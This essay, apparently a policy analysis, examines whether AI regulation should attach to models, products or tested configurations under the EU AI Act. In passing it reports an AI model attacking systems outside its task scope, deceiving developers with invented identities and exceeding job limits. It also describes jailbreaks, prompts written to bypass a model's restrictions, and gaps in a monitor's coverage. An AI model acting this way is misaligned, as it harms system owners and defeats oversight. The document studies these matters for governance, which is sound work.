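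Computation used to run a finished model doesn't count either, because it isn't training. On the same assumptions, one of AISI's 50-million-token hacking attempts would use about 10^20 FLOP with the trillion-parameter model. A hundred thousand such attempts would use as much computation as the threshold amount without adding to the model's training compute. A larger inference budget, like a new scaffold, therefore doesn't affect whether a model meets the threshold.

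The compute count is also approximate, because providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider could report 8×10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 10.4×10^24, just above the threshold. The Commission expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute after release, because it treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model.

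### Testing the case for the model

The case for regulating models rests on four premises. Few companies can train the most capable models, so a regulator has few parties to supervise. Testers can examine one model instead of thousands of products. Every product inherits the abilities of the model it is built on, including the dangerous ones. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them, so testing has to happen before release. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a model to a powerful jet engine, which may be dangerous before anyone knows whether it will go into a civilian or military aircraft.

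There are still far fewer model developers than companies that make products, but the regulated group is growing. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. The class of models above 10^23 FLOP is larger still. On August 29, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent formal requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Those were only the companies that hadn't published detailed training-data summaries and hadn't joined informal talks about compliance. A specialised office can probably supervise dozens of companies, but the argument that developers are few enough to supervise gets weaker each year the threshold stays where it is.

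Testers have a single object to examine, the model's weights, and the developer is the obvious party to provide access to them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand that access for its own evaluations, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. But tests of the same weights can produce different results, as GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

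Products inherit what is in the model's weights, though not all of them make it available to users. A company that reaches a model through the developer's servers may get it only behind the developer's filters, and can add its own restrictions. Other products may add tools or memory that let the agent do more than it did in the developer's tests. So evidence of danger carries over to products better than evidence of safety. If testers get a model to write working attack code, every company that builds on it has reason to worry. A company with a better scaffold or a larger budget may also get such code from a model when the testers could not.

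The premise about recall is strong for models with downloadable weights. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but that won't delete the copies people already have. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model, tighten the filters or limit access, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos to selected partners. For such a model, the worry is theft rather than release. The Commission counts serious security breaches, including theft of the parameters or a model copying them out itself, as incidents that providers of systemic-risk models must report.

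Together, the premises make a good case for having the developer test its model before release, especially if it plans to publish the weights. They don't show that this test can replace later ones, or that training compute is the right way to choose which models to test. A law could assess models but identify the dangerous ones in some other way.

### The objection from o1-mini

The best-known objection to compute thresholds dates from the first reasoning models. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1 and a smaller, cheaper model, o1-mini. It had trained both to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI reported that o1 did better with more of this training and with more time to reason about each question. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, o1-mini scored 70.0% and the larger o1-preview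 44.6%, though o1-mini had less general knowledge.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan used these models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) to argue that training compute was becoming a poor guide to which models are dangerous. That figure leaves out thinking time, and a small model can outperform a larger one on a skill that matters. They proposed regulating companies instead of models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) also listed efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as reasons the EU's thresholds were becoming less useful.

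The example had limits even then. OpenAI didn't publish the training compute of either model, so nobody outside the company could tell whether o1-mini was below 10^25 FLOP. A high score in competition mathematics also doesn't show that a model can cause serious harm.

The objection has since lost some of its force. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count any computation that directly contributes to updating the weights, which includes reinforcement learning. On a natural reading, they also count the computation used to generate the model's private practice answers during that training. Heavy reinforcement learning will therefore move a model closer to the threshold. If tens of models are about to pass 10^25 FLOP, many strong models will be in the class whatever their developers did after pre-training. By 2026, critics were complaining at least as much that the threshold catches too many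 models.

Leaving thinking time out of the threshold has become a more serious problem, because the newer models AISI tested gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. The distillation rule also misses some small models that are very good at one dangerous thing. If a company trained such a model with 2×10^24 FLOP today, the Act's presumption that a model belongs in the class wouldn't cover it, even if it had learned its skill from a parent model far above the threshold.

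### Designation as a correction

Defenders of the Act can reply that the threshold is only a first filter. Recital 111 calls it an "initial" threshold, treats compute as one of several relevant approximations of capability, and presents designation by the Commission as a complement. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that compute is a useful starting point because a developer can estimate it before training begins and others can check it fairly easily. It also concedes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Even so, the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the EU threshold, because exceeding the threshold triggers the presumption but isn't required for designation.

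This is a good reply if the Commission can correct both kinds of mistake, but one kind is much easier to correct. The provider of a harmless model that falls above the threshold has the evidence and a strong motive to complain. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, its provider has no duty to notify anyone and a strong motive to keep quiet, so the Commission has to discover the problem itself or rely on its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026.

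Timing is another weakness. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market. A designation at that stage can still change how a developer runs a hosted model, but if the weights have been published, it comes after the point when testing mattered most by the Act's own logic.

California's legislature considered a rule that would have depended less on an official noticing the problem. In May 2024 the state senate passed a version of SB 1047, a frontier-AI bill that the governor later vetoed. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. Developers of unusually efficient models would have had to apply this second test themselves. It would have caught more models but left developers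 less certain whether the law covered them. Legislators later replaced it with a training-cost requirement of $100 million, which could only narrow the bill's coverage.

As of early October 2026, there was no confirmed report that the Commission had designated any model as having systemic risk, and its list of such models, which Article 52 requires it to publish and keep up to date, had not appeared publicly. The August requests for information to some leading developers covered safety, external evaluations and monitoring after release, but these requests gather evidence and don't classify any model.

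The threshold is also still 10^25 FLOP in the European Commission's consolidated *Article 51*, which includes the amendments in force on July 27, 2026. The Act empowers the Commission to change the figure by itself through a delegated act, without a new law. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way for providers to rebut the classification. By April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

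LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an MLex report on an internal Commission note from February 2026. The note put the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list. That order makes some sense for an office that expects a wave of notifications. But with a higher threshold, the Commission would have to find more small, capable models through designation, and it would judge them by the systemic-risk criteria.

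## Attaching duties to the product

The EU AI Act also regulates finished AI systems, whose duties depend mainly on what the system is for, not on how much computation was used to train its model. If two companies built on the same model weights, one selling a tool that ranks job applicants and the other a tool that tidies spreadsheets, only the first would have to meet the Act's strictest rules for products.

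### Classification by purpose

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. A coding agent such as Codex clearly fits, since it takes a request, works out which commands to run and changes files. A scaffold without a model probably doesn't, because it infers nothing. The Act's recitals treat a model on its own as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. So an agent becomes an AI system when someone joins the model to the scaffold.

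Most of the product duties apply only to high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks, document the system, make human oversight possible and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk under Article 6. It can be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party safety check. It can also have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. Under the 2026 amendments, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

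Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Misuse that the provider could have foreseen is outside the intended purpose by definition.

Annex III lists uses in which a bad decision could damage someone's safety or rights. Breaking into computers isn't one of them, so the hacking skills that AISI measured don't make a coding agent high-risk, however strong they are. The Act deals with that danger mainly through the duties on model providers.

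### An agent with no single purpose

A general-purpose agent is hard to classify this way because the same product can fix code, book a flight or shortlist job applicants. The Commission's draft guidelines make its status depend on how the provider presents it. If the provider's materials describe the agent as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the agent's purpose, which makes it high-risk. Banning a use such as shortlisting candidates in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent doing it. The provider has to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

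A company selling such an agent can either accept high-risk status or exclude high-risk uses in every document and example. If it accepts the status, it would have to assess the agent for uses as different as marking exams and controlling borders, which seems unmanageable for a product whose tools keep changing. Excluding those uses wouldn't change what the agent can do, and a customer who used it for hiring anyway might take on the provider's duties under Article 25. Most sellers will probably choose the exclusions, so the rule may improve their documentation more than their testing.

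The guidelines are firmer about agents sold for a listed use. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. Suppose a hiring agent has one component that copies dates from CVs and another that scores the applicants. The first might qualify for the exemption if it were sold alone. But the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) says the Commission would assess the agent as a whole, so the scoring component would rule out the exemption for the whole agent. Having a person approve each decision wouldn't exempt it either. According to Arthur Cox, another law firm, human involvement doesn't affect classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose. The Commission applies similar reasoning to models, which stay in the systemic-risk class even if they have safeguards.

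These guidelines aren't binding and were still a draft in late July 2026. The Commission has finished its transparency guidelines, which Mayer Brown summarises. An agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't be certain whether its agent will deal with people must design it to disclose this by default wherever such contact is reasonably likely. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not the agent is high-risk.

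The 2026 amendments also contain a ban that suits general-purpose products better than the high-risk rules do. From 2 December 2026, a company may not sell an AI system without taking reasonable safety measures if the system generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery in a way that is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. The company's stated purpose for the system is no defence. Legislators could write a similar rule for agents that attack computers, but it would be harder to apply because security firms legally break into systems with the owners' permission.

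The Commission's FAQ on general-purpose models, meanwhile, deals with agents mostly from the model side, as a factor in designation.

### Paying for harm afterwards

The AI Act sets out what companies must do to prevent harm. Another EU law, the Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, determines who compensates people hurt by a defective product. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

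Article 4 of the directive counts software as a product. The recitals expressly include AI systems and software that people use over the internet, so a hosted agent is a product in the same sense as physical goods are.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else, or if it agrees to another company adding a component. The seller of a hosted agent therefore stays responsible as long as it can change the agent. For instance, the Claude Code bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning appeared long after the product's release. If a bug like that caused damage the directive covers, the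 manufacturer couldn't defend itself by showing that the bug appeared after release.

If a company rents a model, adds a shell tool and sells the result as an assistant for home computers, the company is the manufacturer. If the agent deletes a customer's family photographs, the customer can claim the cost of the lost data. The model's developer may also be liable if the model was a defective component, but it can avoid liability by showing that the fault was in the product's design, for example because the company let the agent delete files without asking.

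Suppose another company adapts the assistant, without the first company's agreement, to control domestic heating. Under Article 8, whoever substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer. Product-safety rules may specify which changes are substantial. Where they set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and either creates a new hazard or raises the risk. The second company's change would probably meet this test, since a badly controlled boiler can injure someone. The company wouldn't be liable for defects in parts of the assistant that its modification didn't affect.

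The directive is easier to apply to general-purpose agents than Article 6 is. To decide whether a product is defective, a court considers its reasonably foreseeable use, among other things, and that use doesn't have to be on a list. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

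But under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. If a hiring agent rejects an applicant because of her age, she can't claim under the directive, and neither can a company whose servers an agent breaks into. The directive also doesn't require anyone to test an agent before selling it, although the risk of paying damages gives sellers a reason to.

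Because this is a directive, it works through national laws, which the member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. They have little freedom to change its contents. A directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company, so someone injured in a country that misses the deadline has to rely on the existing national law. The courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

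China treats software differently under its Supreme People's Court's first general rules for AI disputes, issued on 7 September 2026. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China’s First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) explains that the rules limit product liability to AI in a physical form, such as robots and autonomous vehicles. For an online agent, a claimant normally has to prove fault, and the court divides responsibility according to what the developer, the provider and the user each did.

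### The case for the product, and AlienChat

Supporters of product duties can point out that an agent does harm when someone uses it, after the company that built the product has chosen its tools, permissions and system prompt. The model's developer may know nothing about those choices. The same weights might help with homework in one product and have permission to edit hospital records in another, and testers who examine only the weights can't tell the two products apart.

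AlienChat, a Chinese companion app, is a good test case because its makers had not trained the model. They connected the app to foreign models without a security assessment or registration, according to Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. They also wrote system prompts to get around the model's restrictions on sexual content. Users could create characters for others to chat with, and the app ranked the popular ones and rewarded their creators.

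The South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the app had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid. In a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, 3,618 (29%) contained obscene material, but these chats involved 141 of the 150 users, according to El País's *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026). Some customers complained that the chatbot itself had often steered conversations towards explicit sex.

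The defence argued that the prompts were meant to make the characters more lifelike, and that the content came from private conversations between users and the AI. The Hong Kong news site etnet's *內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* (2026) reports that the trial court disagreed, finding that the app's output was highly controllable and predictable and that the defendants had substantive control over it.

The police, the prosecutors and the courts disagreed about what the offence was, as 刘 (2026) reports for The Beijing News in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. The police detained one defendant for producing obscene material, the prosecutors charged the defendants with disseminating it, and the trial court convicted them of producing it. On 3 December 2026, the appeal court convicted them of both and left their sentences of four years and 18 months unchanged.

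Someone who only disseminates material passes on what another party made, so a dissemination charge leaves open whether the model, its developer or the user was the real author. A conviction for producing the material means that writing a system prompt and building an app around someone else's model can amount to making what the model writes. The appeal court kept the production conviction and added dissemination, but its reasons for the addition aren't public. The trial court had thought that private chats weren't dissemination in the usual sense.

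A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, reached a similar result in another case, now final. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), an article in the Legal Daily, describes how six people bypassed a model's restrictions with altered prompts and added an image generator. The service produced more than 370,000 still images before the police stopped it. The defendants pointed out that users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output. The judge said that the model, which had come with safety filters, was not itself a criminal tool.

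These judgments support attaching duties to the product in one respect. If the makers of an app deliberately brought out an ability, they can't excuse themselves by saying the model already had it. Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion about AlienChat from their definitions, since its makers changed the system's behaviour without changing the model.

The cases don't show that the model's developer should have no duties. The AlienChat prosecution targeted the people behind the app, so the court didn't have to decide whether the foreign developer should have made its restrictions harder to bypass. Both cases also involved people who bypassed safeguards intentionally, or at least knowingly, unlike a company that mistakenly gives an agent one permission too many. A criminal trial after a year of operation is also a poor substitute for an assessment before release.

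### An agent that nobody sold

AlienChat at least had identifiable makers. OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that people can run on their own computers, control through chat apps and connect to a model of their choice. A user might install it, rent a model from a large developer, add a few tools written by strangers and give the agent access to their email. The result is an AI system, but its provider is unclear.

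The scaffold's maintainers wrote the loop and much of the code that controls the tools. But the software they published does no inference until someone connects a model, and they don't know which model or permissions the user will choose. The AI Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency duties. The model's developer supplied the model through its servers and has its own duties for it, but did not assemble this agent.

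Under the Act, a user can also be a provider if they develop a system and put it into service under their own name, even if only for their own use. A recruiter who assembles an agent to rank applicants may therefore be the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of a software company. She is unlikely to know this, and even less likely to have the documentation she would need from the model's developer and the toolmakers.

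Someone who builds an agent to sort his own mail has no high-risk duties under the Act, which also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers, its term for those who use a system. If he lets the agent write to strangers, however, somebody should have designed it to disclose that it is an AI, and on a literal reading that may be him. The maintainers of the scaffold are better placed to do this because they could build the disclosure in for everyone. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's FAQ, "operational control over the resulting system" is a consideration when someone modifies a model. By that standard, too, the user seems to be responsible, since he can change any setting or switch the agent off.

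Product liability has a similar gap. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A private user who builds an agent for himself can count as a manufacturer, but he isn't liable as one because he doesn't place the agent on the market or put it into service in the course of a commercial activity. If his agent deletes a friend's files, the friend could sue the model's developer, but she would have to show that the model was defective. Otherwise she would have to rely on ordinary national law and prove that the user was at fault.

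The Commission could settle some of this in its guidelines on Article 25 and responsibility along the supply chain, which the law firm Paul, Weiss expected in the second or third quarter of 2026. It could, for example, treat an organisation that distributes a ready-to-run scaffold with recommended models as the provider. That reading would be reasonable where a company runs the project as a business, but it would put heavy duties on volunteers who publish code.

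### Starting with the model's developer instead

*Ahead of the Curve*, a 2025 report by the think tank The Future Society, drew a different conclusion from the Act. It argued that the EU should govern agents mainly through the duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Model providers would build the basic safety infrastructure, the companies selling agents would adapt it to their products, and the organisations using the agents would apply it in operation.

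The user-assembled agent is probably the best argument for this order. The company that developed its model may be the only one involved that has a safety team. If that company runs the model on its own servers, it can also screen requests and cut off a customer, whichever scaffold the requests come from. Product companies can do less, because they can't retrain weights they only rent, and a small firm can't repeat the developer's tests for dangerous abilities.

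Some problems also remain in the model however the product changes. Sun and colleagues give the example of Italy's data-protection authority, which restricted ChatGPT in 2023 partly because of how OpenAI had collected personal data for training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and ways for users to exercise their rights, but it didn't publicly clarify whether it had removed the disputed data or isolated it from the model.

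The timing also supports The Future Society's position, since the model duties are already in force and the high-risk duties won't start until December 2027. Those high-risk duties may never apply to a general-purpose agent whose seller carefully excludes high-risk uses.

A model's developer can't assess a product it hasn't seen. It can test whether the model will write malicious commands, and it can publish advice on safe permissions, but it can't know that a customer will connect the agent to a hospital's records. Stronger restrictions in the model, or monitoring of how customers used it, might have stopped AlienChat's makers. But the developer would have learned little from either about the app's rankings and rewards, which encouraged users to make the characters more popular.

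The Future Society's approach also works less well for open-weight models. If someone runs OpenClaw with downloaded weights on his own machine, the developer can't screen his requests or cut off his access. The developer's duties can affect what it releases, but after that only the user can restrict what the agent does.

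## Attaching duties to a tested configuration

A law could limit approval to the tested configuration and require a new assessment for any agent that differs from it. It would then not have to rely on the model's developer or the product's stated purpose.

Suppose a company sells hospitals an agent that drafts discharge letters. The agent's approval might cover one version of the scaffold, read-only access to patient records, no web access and up to 2 million tokens per letter. If the company later let the agent edit records, it would have to go back to the regulator, even though neither the model nor the product's purpose had changed.

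An approval for one exact setup would lapse with the next software update, so approvals would normally cover a range, such as any budget up to 2 million tokens and any selection from a list of tools. Medical device regulators already approve some planned changes in advance. Such an approval covers a region of the inputs to score = f(W, S, T, B), but the tests cover only a few points in that region, so the assessor needs some reason to trust the untested setups.

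### Two models, nine configurations

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but its filters block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic had split an earlier model the same way in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

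In Fable 5.1's hacking filter, a probe of the model's internal activity flags anything that seems related to hacking, and a second model then decides whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests instead, so a Fable user is sometimes talking to a different model.

OpenAI used the name GPT-6 Astra for versions with different limits on what users can do. It rated Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, which no earlier model had reached. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The version for ordinary customers can review code for security but won't create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI limited fuller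 access to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

With the further detail in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one can count at least nine configurations of the two models:

| Developer | Configuration | Who can use it | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | Anyone | Filters for biology and hacking |
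| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 for life sciences | Vetted scientists | Looser biology safeguards |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity (planned at launch) | Vetted defenders | Looser hacking safeguards |
| Anthropic | Claude Security | Enterprise customers | Mythos 5.1 inside a product that finds flaws in code and suggests patches |
| OpenAI | Astra, default | Ordinary customers | Refuses advanced hacking requests |
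| OpenAI | Astra, restricted | Accounts that OpenAI considers risky | Also refuses most requests with both defensive and offensive uses |
| OpenAI | Astra with Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders | Fewer refusals for authorised security work |
| OpenAI | Astra for biology research | Vetted organisations | Fewer refusals for life-science work |
| OpenAI | dots | Users of OpenAI's always-on agents | Astra in another scaffold, with a time budget and its own rules on when to ask the user |

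A model rule would regulate two objects here, and a configuration rule would regulate at least nine. The actual number of configurations is higher because Astra's safeguards also depend on how a customer connects to it. OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions. The monitor can pause a conversation in ChatGPT or Codex, but for some requests through the programming interface it can only raise an alert. It doesn't cover the Chat Completions interface.

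The safeguards greatly affect what a user can get. When asked for proof-of-concept exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised mock attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Daybreak Blue still has limits. With it, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced hacking requests.

Fable and Mythos also perform differently on more ordinary work. TechSpot reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line coding. Both use the same weights, so the filters probably lowered Fable's score by a few points, though some of the gap could be chance.

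### Which Astra did AISI test?

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release with the cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block attacks, switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model attacked simulated software projects outside the scope of its task. It completed a supply-chain attack, hiding malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

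This result doesn't exactly describe any version that OpenAI offered to customers. The public version has its classifiers on, and even OpenAI's trusted-access programmes keep some monitoring. The result probably best matches a release whose filters have failed or a stolen copy of the weights.

Other parts of AISI's setup also affected Astra's behaviour. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks on outside targets, but only occasionally. An agent with a person answering its questions would have been a different configuration and might have behaved better.

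The same difficulty came up in December, when AISI reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models' safeguards were again off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI thought better scaffolding or a larger budget could improve the results. It also reports that a mistake in the network's router made the start easier for the models than intended.

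TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* says OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. OpenAI and AISI can both be right, because AISI tested what the model can do without its filters, while OpenAI described a configuration that AISI hadn't tested.

AISI's results would be the relevant evidence under a model rule, because the safeguards don't change how that rule classifies the model. Under a configuration rule, the results would be a good reason to refuse approval for an unfiltered release, but approving the public version would require repeating the tests with the filters on.

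### Does the danger follow the configuration?

Supporters of a configuration rule have to show that the danger depends on the configuration, that someone can list the configurations in use, and that someone can hold users to the approved ones.

The jump from 2.4% to 92% is strong evidence for the first claim, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that a scaffold alone can make a large difference. But configurations that share weights aren't independent. Someone who jailbreaks Fable 5.1, by prompting it past its safeguards, turns it into something closer to Mythos 5.1 without anybody's approval. Anthropic considers this extremely difficult but not impossible.

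People can also combine configurations. OpenAI worries about users who spread a harmful project over several sessions, accounts, products and tools so that each step looks permissible. For example, Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, so an attacker could use it to find a flaw and then use a less restricted model to develop the exploit. A regulator who assessed the two configurations separately might find nothing wrong with the first, so the claim that duties should attach to a tested configuration is only partly true.

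### 384 configurations

Now consider a fairly modest coding agent. It has three reasoning levels and two safeguard levels, runs in any of four scaffolds, and comes with four optional tools. Each tool can be on or off, which gives 2^4 = 16 tool sets. The total is

3 × 2 × 4 × 16 = 384 configurations.

Every further optional tool doubles this number, so an agent with ten of them would have 24,576.

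Testing all 384 configurations would be expensive but not absurd. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 12 runs of each configuration would cost about $774,000. Time is a tighter constraint. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, and METR relied mainly on information from the company, with a small number of its own tests. A tester with ten days would have to finish more than 38 configurations a day, and that would assess only one of the agent's dangers.

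The list would also go out of date quickly. Each scaffold appears in 96 of the configurations, so one scaffold update, such as the one that introduced Claude Code's memory bug, would mean retesting a quarter of the list. The count also leaves out system prompts, memory, permissions and any tools that users connect themselves, and nobody could write a complete list of those.

### Testing only the strongest

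The natural reply is that nobody needs to test all 384, because if the strongest configuration is safe enough, the weaker ones should be as well. This assumes that extra tools or budget never lower performance:

f(W, S, T, B) ≤ f(W, S, T′, B′)

whenever T′ contains every tool in T and B′ is at least as large as B. If looser safeguards never lower performance either, a tester could run each scaffold once, with all the tools, the highest reasoning level and the loosest safeguards. Scaffolds have no natural order from weak to strong, so the tester would still need all four of them, but four tests is a great deal better than 384.

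The assumption is only roughly true. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort often fails to improve results. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 says that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at "high" effort, not "max". An extra tool could plausibly worsen results too, by filling up the agent's context or leading it to use a worse method.

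Removing a model's safeguards doesn't always raise its score. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40, while a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals scored 0.35. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two other biology tests. OpenAI reports whichever result is closer to its danger threshold, which is a sensible precaution when nobody knows beforehand which version will score higher.

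Which model is strongest also depends on the task. OpenAI skipped the Critical-level biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model, because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones, and this was probably safe. But Astra, which is much stronger than Sol overall, did worse at predicting how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve. Astra's better-scoring version had an error score of 12.58, compared with 11.35 for Sol. Testing only the flagship would have missed the more worrying result.

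These reversals are small, and none of the scores crossed OpenAI's thresholds. For dangerous abilities, it seems reasonable to test the configurations that look strongest and leave a safety margin.

The shortcut works much less well for carelessness. OpenAI tested whether dots keep to the limits of each job in a long series. They exceeded those limits in 8.6% of runs with five jobs between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten, though never with severe consequences. An explicit reasoning budget improved the results in the longer series. The configuration with the most reasoning may therefore be the safest here, and testing only that one would underestimate the problem.

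The tester could also test some configurations chosen at random. If 19 of the 384 were dangerous, and a test always revealed the danger, a random sample of 60 would catch at least one of them about 96% of the time. Random testing would help more with faults that honest users run into by accident than with attackers, who need only one dangerous configuration and can keep looking until they find it.

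### Holding users to an approved configuration

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can enforce some of the conditions of an approval, because it decides which filters run, how many tokens a request may use and which accounts get special access. For example, OpenAI requires individuals to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, although it still counts hijacked accounts as a threat.

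The developer has much less control over the scaffold and tools, because customers can supply their own. OpenAI's monitor can't link some API requests into one sequence, so it may not detect that they come from the same agent. A hosted model can therefore have its approved safeguards in place while running in an unapproved scaffold.

Developers lose even that control when they release a model's weights openly. Suppose a company publishes a model approved for use with one scaffold, no shell tool and an output filter. Anyone who downloads it can ignore all three conditions and train away its refusals. The approval would describe only how the developer hoped people would use the model. To take the risk seriously, an assessor would have to assume that somebody will run the most dangerous configuration possible, including one with altered weights, which amounts to assessing the model.

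A configuration rule could still bind organisations that don't hide their use of open-weight models. A bank's supervisor can inspect the agent the bank runs, whoever trained its model, and require approved tools and permissions. The rule could therefore do some good for agents in banks and hospitals, though it would do very little to stop a criminal who has downloaded a model.

### What system cards disclose

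A lighter duty would require developers to publish the configuration behind each test result, whether or not anyone has to approve it. Anthropic and OpenAI already do much of this.

In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it will specify which model each section evaluated. The hacking results all come from Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. In ExploitBench, one of these tests, a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The card specifies that the model used a scaffold from the benchmark's makers and had up to 300 turns per attempt. Anthropic ran the test once letting the model stop when it liked, and once with the scaffold automatically telling it to keep trying if it gave up early. A report could easily omit that automatic message, but it raised the model's average score from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16.

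The card has no comparable results for Fable 5.1, the version most people can use. Anthropic argues that Fable's filters triggered consistently on these tests, so Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. This argument is convincing for writing exploits, which the filters are meant to stop, but less convincing for finding flaws in source code. Fable permits that task, so users may get the newer model's full ability there. The card is also inconsistent about Mythos 5.1, describing its safeguards as more permissive in one place and absent in another. A regulator would need to know which is true of the version people can use.

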